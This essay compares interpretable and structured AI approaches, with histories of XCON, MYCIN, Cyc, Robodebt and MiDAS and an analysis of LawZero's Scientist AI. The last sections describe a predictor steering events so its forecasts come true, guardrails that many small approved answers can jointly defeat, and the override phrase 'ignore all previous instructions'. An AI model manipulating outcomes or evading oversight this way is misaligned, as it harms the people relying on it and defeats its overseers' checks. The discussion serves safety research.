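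No single readable model is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 of them on 216 tables. On the 137 tables where the answer was a number, additive models and methods that search for a short formula tended to perform best. On the 79 with yes-or-no answers, it found no stable ranking, and properties of the data such as size or class balance didn't reliably predict which model would perform best. Models optimised for brevity also took significantly longer to train.

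### Causal models of thousands of genes

A causal model has to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose advertising brings people into a shop, and visitors buy things. An ordinary model trained on both advertising and visits may learn that only visits matter. If the owner then doubles the advertising figure but leaves the number of visits unchanged, the model predicts no extra sales. A causal model first predicts the new number of visits and then the sales. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) combines causal graphs with additive models and short formulas, and reports competitive results in both prediction and such what-if questions.

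Someone has to supply the causal graph, which gets much harder as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, four allow 543, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. With 1,000 variables there are 999,000 possible arrows, and no algorithm can check every combination.

Biologists want to know which genes control which others. They can use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to switch off one gene in a cell and then measure the activity of the rest. *CausalBench* (2022) used data from over 400,000 such samples to test methods for recovering the network of links between genes. Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark checks whether switching off the first gene in a proposed link changes the activity of the second, and how many causal links a method misses.

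Methods that use interventions did better on artificial data, but on the real cells they didn't beat methods that ignored the interventions. In theory they should have a large advantage, because interventions can reveal the direction of an arrow in a causal graph. Methods based on causal theory also didn't beat other methods on the real cells. The variables in this benchmark are measured and have names, so grounding is not the main difficulty. The results are a reason not to rely on a causal graph just because an algorithm recovered similar graphs from simulated data. They don't count against graphs that experts draw and test one arrow at a time, but experts can't do that for thousands of genes.

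### Exact probabilities for images and text

Exact inference in a general Bayesian network can take far too long, so some researchers build probabilistic models in a form that guarantees quick answers. One such form is a probabilistic circuit, which uses only weighted sums and products. For the three-variable pavement model, the circuit is:

0.2 × rain × wet × (0.3 × on + 0.7 × off) + 0.8 × no rain × (0.3 × on × wet + 0.7 × off × dry)

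To find the probability that the pavement is wet, we replace "wet" with 1 and "dry" with 0. We also replace everything about the rain and the sprinkler with 1, because we don't know their values. The result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, as before. Answering any question about some of the variables takes one pass through the circuit, however large it is. A typical language model gives the probability of the next word, but has no equally direct way to calculate the probability of a missing word in the middle of a sentence.

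This is possible because a product may only multiply parts that deal with different variables, but that restriction can also make the circuit enormous. Suppose the left half of a picture consists of 100 random black or white pixels, and the right half is a copy of it. A circuit that pairs each pixel with its copy needs only 100 small sums, but one that first divides the picture into left and right halves needs a separate term for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. In real photographs, the same object can appear anywhere and at any size, so no single division suits them all. Sentences have the same problem, because a word can depend on another word almost any distance away. Neural networks don't have this restriction, and the leading image generators and language models are all neural networks.

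### Hand-written bots in NetHack

Supporters of structured systems used to cite NetHack, a difficult computer game in which players explore a dungeon. In a 2021 contest, hand-written bots beat trained neural networks, although no bot came close to finishing the game.

NetHack suits hand-written bots because its screen consists of characters with known meanings. A programmer can write "if health is low, retreat" without teaching the bot to recognise images. Players had also spent decades writing down good strategies, while a learning system had to discover them by playing very long games with few rewards.

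The result is dated because the contest compared people's programs with the learning methods of 2021. Today's AI agents can read a strategy guide and write code, so one could write a NetHack bot itself. That bot would be a structured program produced by a neural network. The contest therefore shows that explicit programs could beat neural networks on a large task in 2021, but not that people can still write better programs than AI agents can.

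### Counterexamples to the usual pattern

These results mostly fit a pattern in which structured models lose little accuracy when the inputs are already meaningful measurements, but a lot when they are pixels, sound or text. Zapata Gonzalez similarly separates tables from images and language.

Proteins are the clearest exception. Biologists know which amino acid each letter in a protein's sequence stands for, yet the system that made the breakthrough in predicting proteins' shapes was AlphaFold2, a deep network. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes it as a model whose creators can't fully explain how it works. AlphaFold2 predicts in minutes a structure that used to take months or years to determine in a laboratory, and DeepMind has used it to predict more than 200 million structures.

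So meaningful inputs aren't enough to make a simple model accurate. The shape of a protein depends on how distant parts of the chain interact, and a given chain usually folds in much the same way, so little of a simple model's error can be put down to noise. Bike rentals are a milder case. Words have meanings too, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how they combine, whereas a character on NetHack's screen usually means much the same thing wherever it appears. A better rule is that structured models lose little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful and the answer depends on only a few combinations of them, or when there is so much noise that nobody could predict the remaining variation.

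Rudin offers an exception in the other direction, image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, such a classifier matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these classifiers are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and told Quanta Magazine that the approach also worked for mammograms.

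But most of such a classifier is still a deep network. A person can see which two patches it matched, and could notice if it was matching something irrelevant. Rudin cites a network that read chest X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. A patch showing that word would reveal the problem. But if the patches show two birds' heads, the person can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their shape or the blur behind them. The final sum is readable and reduces accuracy very little, because a deep network still does the difficult part of turning pixels into useful numbers to add.

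## Records of readable systems in use

A benchmark tests a model once, on fixed data, but an organisation that relies on a model has to update it when products or laws change, answer people who dispute its decisions, and switch it off if it does harm. The histories of several readable systems show how much their readability helped with these tasks.

### XCON, from 250 rules to 6,200

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their VAX-11 computers from a list of several hundred. A typical computer needed about 90 components, and many orders left out something essential or combined parts that wouldn't work together. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on a rule-based system to check and complete the orders. Digital later named it XCON.

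*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) translates one of the program's rules, which has eight conditions, into English. Roughly, if the program is fitting modules, has picked one that connects terminals, and has found a suitable slot for it, it should next check whether the panel has room. Someone who knows the parts can judge a rule like this without reading the others.

The rule counts in the table come from McDermott, *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The table's last three dates are years of publication.

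| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | After five months of questioning experts |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | After fixes and new features |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's staff take over maintenance |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also covers the more complicated PDP-11 family |
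| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is rewriting it in a new language |

Explicit rules helped a lot at first. Digital had failed three times to automate order configuration with conventional programs, at least partly, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because it was hard to see how the pieces of those programs interacted. McDermott's team added a second pass for incomplete orders and support for particular customers' special requirements with almost no change to XCON's existing rules. By 1986, XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders and had made the work faster and more accurate.

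Reading the rules didn't reveal which ones were missing, though. In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the system ready for regular use. People at Digital expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Between May and December 1980, however, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. McDermott writes that the reports were split fairly evenly among wrong part descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input and mistaken complaints. So roughly a quarter of all orders exposed a fault in XCON's own data or rules. The staff could at least trace each fault to its source and give it to someone to fix.

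The rules became harder to change as their number grew. XCON checked every rule against the current state of the order, and if two applied, it used the more specific one. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the next free slot, and an engineer adds another for disk controllers in cabinets with poor cooling. The new rule now overrides the old one in those cabinets, although the old rule's text hasn't changed and doesn't mention cooling. To predict what an edit will do, the engineer has to know which other rules could apply in the same situation. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might interact.

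The 1980 rewrite removed a third of the rules, even though the new version could do more. It dropped about 150 of them because they were redundant, too narrow or needlessly complicated. McDermott concluded early on that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a set of rules convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand, and expected to need at least one more rewrite.

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules were changing every year, or around 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance problem a "nightmare". It cites as a major cause that nobody had properly specified what each rule was for, which made the rules hard to understand and modify.

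XCON is an awkward case for one of the older arguments for logic. MIRI's 2013 post quotes Galliers, who argued in 1988 that a theory written as logical axioms is open to examination, whereas the properties of ordinary computer code are often implicit in the whole system, so nobody can investigate what one part contributes. XCON's rules were explicit, but its maintainers had the same problem as with ordinary code, because what a rule did depended on how the program chose between rules. This isn't true of an axiom.

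A more restricted format may avoid some of this. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast as Digital's computers. AT&T's engineers described the equipment in a language that deliberately could not express negation and had only limited ways to express alternatives. These restrictions let software detect contradictions automatically, often before anyone ran the program. With a little help, product experts understood the descriptions and corrected misunderstandings in them. This evidence comes from the system's developers, who give no figures for the cost of maintenance. But it agrees with a doctoral thesis, Bottaci (1985), which found that rules were no easier or harder to extend than other formats, because ease of extension depends on how people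 organise the knowledge.

### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Yu and colleagues (1979) asked specialists to rate its treatments for meningitis without knowing who or what had chosen them. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care, but it became a model for later rule systems, partly because it could explain its reasoning. If a doctor asked why it had requested a piece of information, it displayed the rule that used that information.

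William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they were not enough. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nothing in MYCIN recorded this. A student, or an engineer who has to update the rule, needs to know the reason for it to work out when to break it. For example, a related drug that doesn't stain teeth might be acceptable, and a child who will die without tetracycline should have it.

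MYCIN's numbers were also less clear than they looked. One rule covers patients who have bacterial meningitis and take steroids, and gives the bacterium E. coli a value of 0.4. Clancey explains that such values generally combine how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A reader would probably mistake the 0.4 for a probability and might try to check it against hospital records, but records of past infections can't confirm or refute such a combined value.

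Other knowledge was hidden in the order of the rules. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. So it might ask whether a patient was an alcoholic before asking about steroids just because the first question came from rule 535 and the second from rule 543. A student could easily imagine a medical reason for this order when there was none. In other cases, the order of conditions inside a rule did reflect an expert's strategy, but MYCIN had no record of the strategy and couldn't explain it.

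The reasons behind some rules may never have been available to write down. Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been using them. A fully traceable rule can therefore pass on an expert's habit without giving anyone a way to check whether the habit is sound.

### Cyc's 30 million assertions

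Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to avoid opaque models by writing knowledge out explicitly. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, which earlier rule systems lacked. Wolfram's *Logic, Math and AI* describes his method as writing facts about the world as statements of logic, then finding ways to combine them to reach conclusions. For example, from "every oak is a tree" and "every tree eventually dies", a program can conclude that a particular oak will die, and can list the statements it used.

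Douglas Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that philosophers had worked out how to reason from assertions more than a century ago, when they invented formal logic. The remaining problem was doing it fast enough. With 30 million assertions, a single step of reasoning has about 450 trillion pairs to consider. Cyc handled this with more than 1,000 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one type of problem, and rarely or never fell back on a general method. It also divided its knowledge into contexts, so that "vampires don't exist" could be true in the real world and "Dracula is a vampire" could be true in a novel.

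In *Obituary for Cyc*, a critical history based on archival research, Liu (2025) estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start learning by reading texts and running experiments. Liu finds that it never did, and that after 40 years there is still no evidence of general intelligence.

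Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They listed 16 abilities they thought a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining each step of its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against a conclusion, and withdrawing a conclusion when new facts contradict it. They held that Cyc had most of these abilities to some degree and that the language models of the time did not. After Lenat died later that year, Marcus conceded in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Cyc would not become a drop-in replacement for language models, but maintained that somebody still had to do what Lenat had attempted.

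Lenat and Marcus mostly defend how Cyc reasons, while Liu judges what it achieved, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cyc did have some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the Cleveland Clinic was working with Cyc's commercial partner to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in plain English, and the system was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each patient it picked. A doctor reading that reasoning could notice, for instance, that the system had misread the date of an operation.

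Liu has the stronger case on the record as a whole, though. Cyc had 40 years to show that its kind of reasoning would scale, and the 2023 defence of it relied on its founder's word instead of results others could check. Marcus's complaint that AI lacks common sense was about the models of 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

Cyc's size and secrecy also limited the value of its readability. Someone who spent ten seconds on each assertion would need about 40 working years to read them all, as one would expect if knowledge of the world is unavoidably large. Liu blames Cycorp, Lenat's company, for keeping its work so secret that outsiders had trouble evaluating it. They could learn more about an opaque network with published weights than about readable assertions they weren't allowed to see.

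### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The clearest success for readability is the case of a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The best was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, scored 0.77.

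One of the researchers had also trained a rule system on the same data, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors on the project saw the rule and recognised that it reflected the effect of treatment, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had almost certainly learned the same thing about asthma, and the researchers could have corrected that. They were more worried that it might have learned similar patterns that the rule system had not, because they had no way to see them. They chose logistic regression, although it was much less accurate.

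In 2015, Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model no longer had to be less accurate. They trained an additive model, with terms for some pairs of inputs, on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.85. The model again gave a lower risk to people with asthma, and anyone could see this on a graph. It also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get care sooner.

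Correcting an additive model is simple. If its asthma term multiplies the odds of death by 0.74, a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of 7.6%. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term, which restores the 10%, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other terms stay the same. By contrast, if engineers dropped the asthma column and retrained the model, it might relearn part of the effect from chronic lung disease, which often occurs with asthma.

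The repair still requires knowledge that the data don't contain. Hospitals had sent few asthma patients home, so the records can't show how many would have died there, and deleting the term amounts to guessing that asthma makes no difference. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. If the model had underestimated a risk that doctors were unsure about, the graph would have looked plausible. The team found the fault during research, so nobody had to persuade a hospital to give up a system it already relied on.

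### A five-point score in current use

British hospitals assess pneumonia with a much simpler model, called CURB-65. The patient gets one point for each of the following:

- confusion
- blood urea above 7 millimoles per litre
- at least 30 breaths a minute
- low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic)
- age 65 or over

Lim, van der Eerden and colleagues (2003) developed the score from 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. They used about 80% of the patients to build it, with these results:

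| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3% | 17% | 41.5% | 57% |

When Chalmers and colleagues (2010) pooled later studies, CURB-65 had an AUC of 0.80, and the Pneumonia Severity Index, which needs 20 items of information, had an AUC of 0.81. This supports Rudin's argument that short models can match longer ones on noisy medical data, although neither score is a deep network.

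A doctor can see at a glance that CURB-65 doesn't include asthma or blood oxygen levels. A 40-year-old with severe asthma who is struggling to breathe could score zero, so British guidelines tell doctors to combine the score with their own judgement. But the score has the same weakness as the models of the 1990s, because it also comes from patients whom hospitals had treated. The weakness is less dangerous in CURB-65 because its five items happen to raise the risk even with treatment.

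### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme had one of the simplest rules a government has ever automated. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and they got less if they earned more. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual income from tax records. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, often by finding payslips that were several years old, the system assumed:

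income in each fortnight = annual income / 26

This is right only for people who earn the same amount all year. A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, without benefits, and then receive benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The formula gives an income of $500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the system calculates that the government overpaid the student by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and issues a bill for $2,600 that the student doesn't owe.

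In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Michigan's MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could accuse people, find them guilty and fine them without human involvement. It followed logic trees, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If its records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, it ruled that they had committed fraud, and the penalty could be four times the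 disputed amount. The claimants in the case also alleged that MiDAS spread a person's income evenly over a whole quarter, which is essentially the same error as in Robodebt.

The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the decisions:

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan wrongly accused about 44,000 people in total. Staff seem to have prevented many errors, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases. They were still involved in almost 10,000 false findings.

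In both systems, the variables had accurate names and the rules did what their designers intended. The mistake was to treat an average, or a person's silence, as proof of something it couldn't establish. A formal proof that either program followed its specification would have succeeded, but it wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

### Whether readability helped anyone stop them

People found Robodebt's fault early. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income this way might not be lawful. By early 2017, journalists and welfare groups were explaining the problem with examples much like the student's, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, was ruling that averages couldn't establish a debt. An opaque risk score would have been much harder to criticise so precisely. Yet the government kept using averages until November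 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning.

The Royal Commission's report explains much of the delay. Officials left the legal problem out of the proposal that went to the cabinet, and the departments later misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. The government didn't appeal against Carney's rulings. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, the rulings helped almost nobody except the people who had brought the cases. When Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. The simplicity of the rule probably helped, since the government had little to say in its defence.

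MiDAS ran for 22 months before Michigan stopped its automatic findings, four months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit. Its rules were explicit to the people who ran it but not to the people accused. In *Cahoo*, the claimants complained that the agency didn't even tell them why it suspected them. Someone who receives only a demand for money is no better off if a logic tree produced it than if a neural network did.

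Incentives seem to have affected how quickly people acted more than readability did. An XCON mistake delayed a computer that a customer hadn't yet paid for, so Digital employed people to find and fix mistakes. The pneumonia researchers wanted to protect patients and could drop their own model. But each false debt counted as a saving for the Australian government until somebody successfully challenged it. Readability made the fault easy to demonstrate, but the people harmed still needed a court to make the government respond.

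### Why the cases are hard to compare

None of these histories has a control group. Nobody ran Robodebt alongside an opaque system that made the same number of mistakes, so we can't tell whether its readability shortened or prolonged its use. XCON comes closest to a comparison, because it succeeded where three conventional programs had failed. But McDermott's team started later, had a manual and an engineer who had already broken the task into parts, and chose to begin with the easier of Digital's two computer families.

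Secrecy makes it harder to assign blame. Robodebt and MiDAS show what happens when institutions ignore or conceal rules that people could easily understand. They don't show whether people can understand such rules in practice, and an advocate of structured models can fairly say that readability had no chance to help in Michigan. But a safety method that works only when the operator is willing to disclose the rules and listen to objections will be least useful against the operators who cause the most trouble.

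The cases are also famous ones, which makes them a selective sample. Researchers retell the asthma story because someone read the rules and noticed the fault. If a doctor reads a model's rules, misses a fault and approves the model, there may be nothing to report until patients die, and perhaps not even then. The sample of known failures is just as selective. Robodebt became known through hundreds of thousands of victims and a royal commission, but a faulty rule that wrongly refuses a few dozen people a year could run for decades without anyone recording it as a failure.

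## Current designs that combine learned predictors with explicit structure

People wrote the knowledge in XCON, MYCIN and Cyc by hand, which limited how much those systems could contain. Most current proposals leave the learning to neural networks and put explicit structure inside or around them. Scientist AI would use a network trained to give probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Guaranteed safe AI would let a network act only after a separate program has proved its actions acceptable. Other researchers use language models to write programs that model the world. All of these designs contain opaque networks, so it matters which parts people can read and what they still have to test.

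| Design | Readable part | Learned part | Where to check grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | The statements, the explanations and the code that decides what to release | The networks that estimate probabilities and propose explanations | Whether the network gives each statement its ordinary meaning |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The specification, the proof and, in the stronger versions, the world model | The system that chooses actions, and often part of the world model | Whether the model's variables and limits match the real system |
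| World models written as programs | The program | The language model that writes it, and any detector that supplies its inputs | Whether the inputs are right and whether the program omits anything important |

### Variables named by sentences

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Its central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that receives a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Each statement names a yes-or-no variable, so "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, has to be turned into a statement such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!"

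The Predictor takes these names as input, so changing one could change its answer. By contrast, renaming "rain" to "K7" in the pavement model, which is a Bayesian network, doesn't affect its calculations. Wentworth's premise that a model never uses its labels therefore doesn't hold for the Predictor. But the network uses the words only as it learned to in training.

The training data have to distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven theorems are recorded as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data include only the fact that the website made this claim. Bengio and colleagues call this process "contextualisation".

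The Predictor then has to judge whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has a 0.5 probability of being true, and a newspaper would print it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one newspaper prints it, the probability that it is true rises to 0.8. If a second newspaper investigates independently and also prints it, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the second newspaper only copied the first, the probability stays at 0.8. A model trained to imitate text would learn how often people repeat the claim rather than how likely it is to be true.

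Whenever a source asserts x, the system must consider "x is true" as a possible explanation for the assertion. Bengio and colleagues expect such hidden facts to be useful in training because one fact can explain many records. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous can explain laboratory results, warnings in several languages and the deaths of people who swallowed it.

They also point out that evidence has to fix a statement's meaning, because its wording doesn't. This evidence includes paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements that all involve the same fact. They argue that giving a statement a hidden, different meaning would make it harder for a network to explain all this evidence compactly.

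That argument is strongest where measurements are plentiful. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A network that interpreted "stress causes ulcers" as "most doctors say that stress causes ulcers" would have explained the medical literature of 1970 well. Biopsies that showed bacteria, and patients who recovered on antibiotics, later made it possible to distinguish the two meanings. In a field with many opinions and few measurements, the network could learn the wrong meaning, much as a predictor can learn a reasoning shortcut. Bengio and colleagues propose tests that use translations, contradictions, and pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert a fact or report a claim.

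### A Bayesian target and an Explainer

The Predictor is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which assigns probabilities to a broad set of hypotheses by combining each one's starting weight with how well it explains the data. The hypotheses are causal models written as programs, and shorter programs start with more weight. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the starting weights, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of giving it. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

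These causal programs define the answers that the network should give, but nobody writes down or stores the programs, and the network only approximates their answers. An auditor can therefore query the Predictor about any statement but can't inspect the causal model behind its answer.

A second learned component, the Explainer, makes part of the reasoning visible. To estimate whether the pavement is wet, it might propose the statement "it rained". The Predictor then estimates the probability of rain, and the probability of a wet pavement with and without rain. With the numbers from the pavement model, these give a 0.44 probability that the pavement is wet.

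The system can repeat this with other sets of statements, average the results and show the statements to the user. If the Predictor outputs 0.6 when queried directly, its outputs are inconsistent, which training is meant to penalise.

This is better than an explanation added afterwards by a separate method, because the stated probabilities help produce the answer. But each probability comes from a neural network. A user who wants to know why the pavement has a 0.3 chance of being wet without rain needs another explanation, which will rest on further unexplained numbers. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network may contain beliefs it can't express in words, so their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model has learned.

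### Predicting events without steering them

Rewarding a system for accurate predictions can lead it to influence events so that its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To avoid this, the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero calls this requirement consequence-invariance. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

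A critic of an earlier version of Scientist AI objected that a system will predict less accurately if it ignores the effects of its own predictions. The 2026 design addresses this by treating the release of a prediction as an intervention, like wetting the pavement with a bucket. Suppose that a bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.5q if the system publishes the probability q, because a higher published probability makes more customers withdraw their money. The forecast is right only if q = 0.1 + 0.5q, so the system should publish 0.2.

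Some forecasts have several such solutions. If customers withdraw their money only after seeing a high forecast, either a low or a high forecast may come true. Ordinary code outside the network, called the scaffold, then chooses between them by a written rule that people can read and audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

### The guardrail

The scaffold also uses the Predictor to check whether an answer is safe to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm. The scaffold therefore returns "noprediction" instead of the 55% estimate.

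The rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

increase in risk = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If withholding the answer about the toxin leaves a 1% risk, releasing it increases the risk by about 3.7 on this scale. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 1.1% increases it by only 0.1 on the same scale. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks the first answer and releases the second.

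Small increases can add up, though. If 50 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and their effects combine, the risk rises from 1% to about 60%, even though the guardrail approved every answer. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole period of use, but leave developers of concrete systems to show how limits on single answers keep the total below it. They also assume withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency ward.

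People can read the threshold and the definition of harm, but the probabilities come from the network, so the guardrail has the same weakness as the braking rule that depends on a pedestrian detector. Its one advantage is that a good Bayesian predictor would represent doubts about what "harm" means as uncertainty, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

LawZero also expects the design to resist some familiar attacks on chatbots. If a document contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system records that somebody wrote them, and it has no training that would lead it to obey them. Bengio and colleagues leave attacks on the training data or the sorting process to future work.

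### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above the limit for the whole period of use. Their main theorem is:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

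The proof is that after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most R × C, so the dangerous share of all the groups combined is also at most R × C. The safety case therefore depends on whether R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes.

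They give that tiny number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes can share a cause. If the network has learned the wrong concept of encouraging self-harm, it may misjudge all 10,000 replies in the same way, and the probability of all those mistakes is the probability of learning that one wrong concept. DeepProbLog's misread digits show that such wrong concepts can arise without anyone rewarding them.

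The reply is that an exact Bayesian posterior would stay uncertain between interpretations that fit the data equally well, so the guardrail would be cautious. DeepProbLog, by contrast, was confident in one wrong interpretation. Scientist AI's safety therefore depends heavily on whether a real network approximates the posterior closely enough to be uncertain in the same cases. The paper's appendices describe a related risk, that harmful errors may lie in directions in which the network can vary a lot with little effect on its training error. R could then be much larger than the simple argument implies.

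Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and a system guarded by the exact posterior would be safe, then the real system becomes safe in the limit. This gives no assurance about a Predictor that is still some distance from the posterior.

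### What Scientist AI has yet to show

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a system can satisfy the bound and still cause harm if the data contain no sign of the hazard. The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. It assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the starting weights to produce a harmful result.

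The most basic missing part is an algorithm for contextualisation. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't provide a complete method. Sorting statements into facts and claims is hard. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but elsewhere say that a scientific theory should count as a claim when people communicate it. Mistakes could be serious, because the Predictor takes recorded facts as true and adjusts its other beliefs to fit them. If the system recorded a false statement as a claim, the statement would be only one piece of evidence among many.

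Scientist AI would also have to be capable enough for people to use. Bengio and colleagues argue that it need not lose any of a language model's abilities, because contextualisation only adds information to the text, and one could in principle recover next-word predictions from the probabilities of statements. They have not tested this. The Predictor can't start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that Scientist AI is still a neural-network design, and that it would take substantial research to learn whether it can be combined with the usual training methods.

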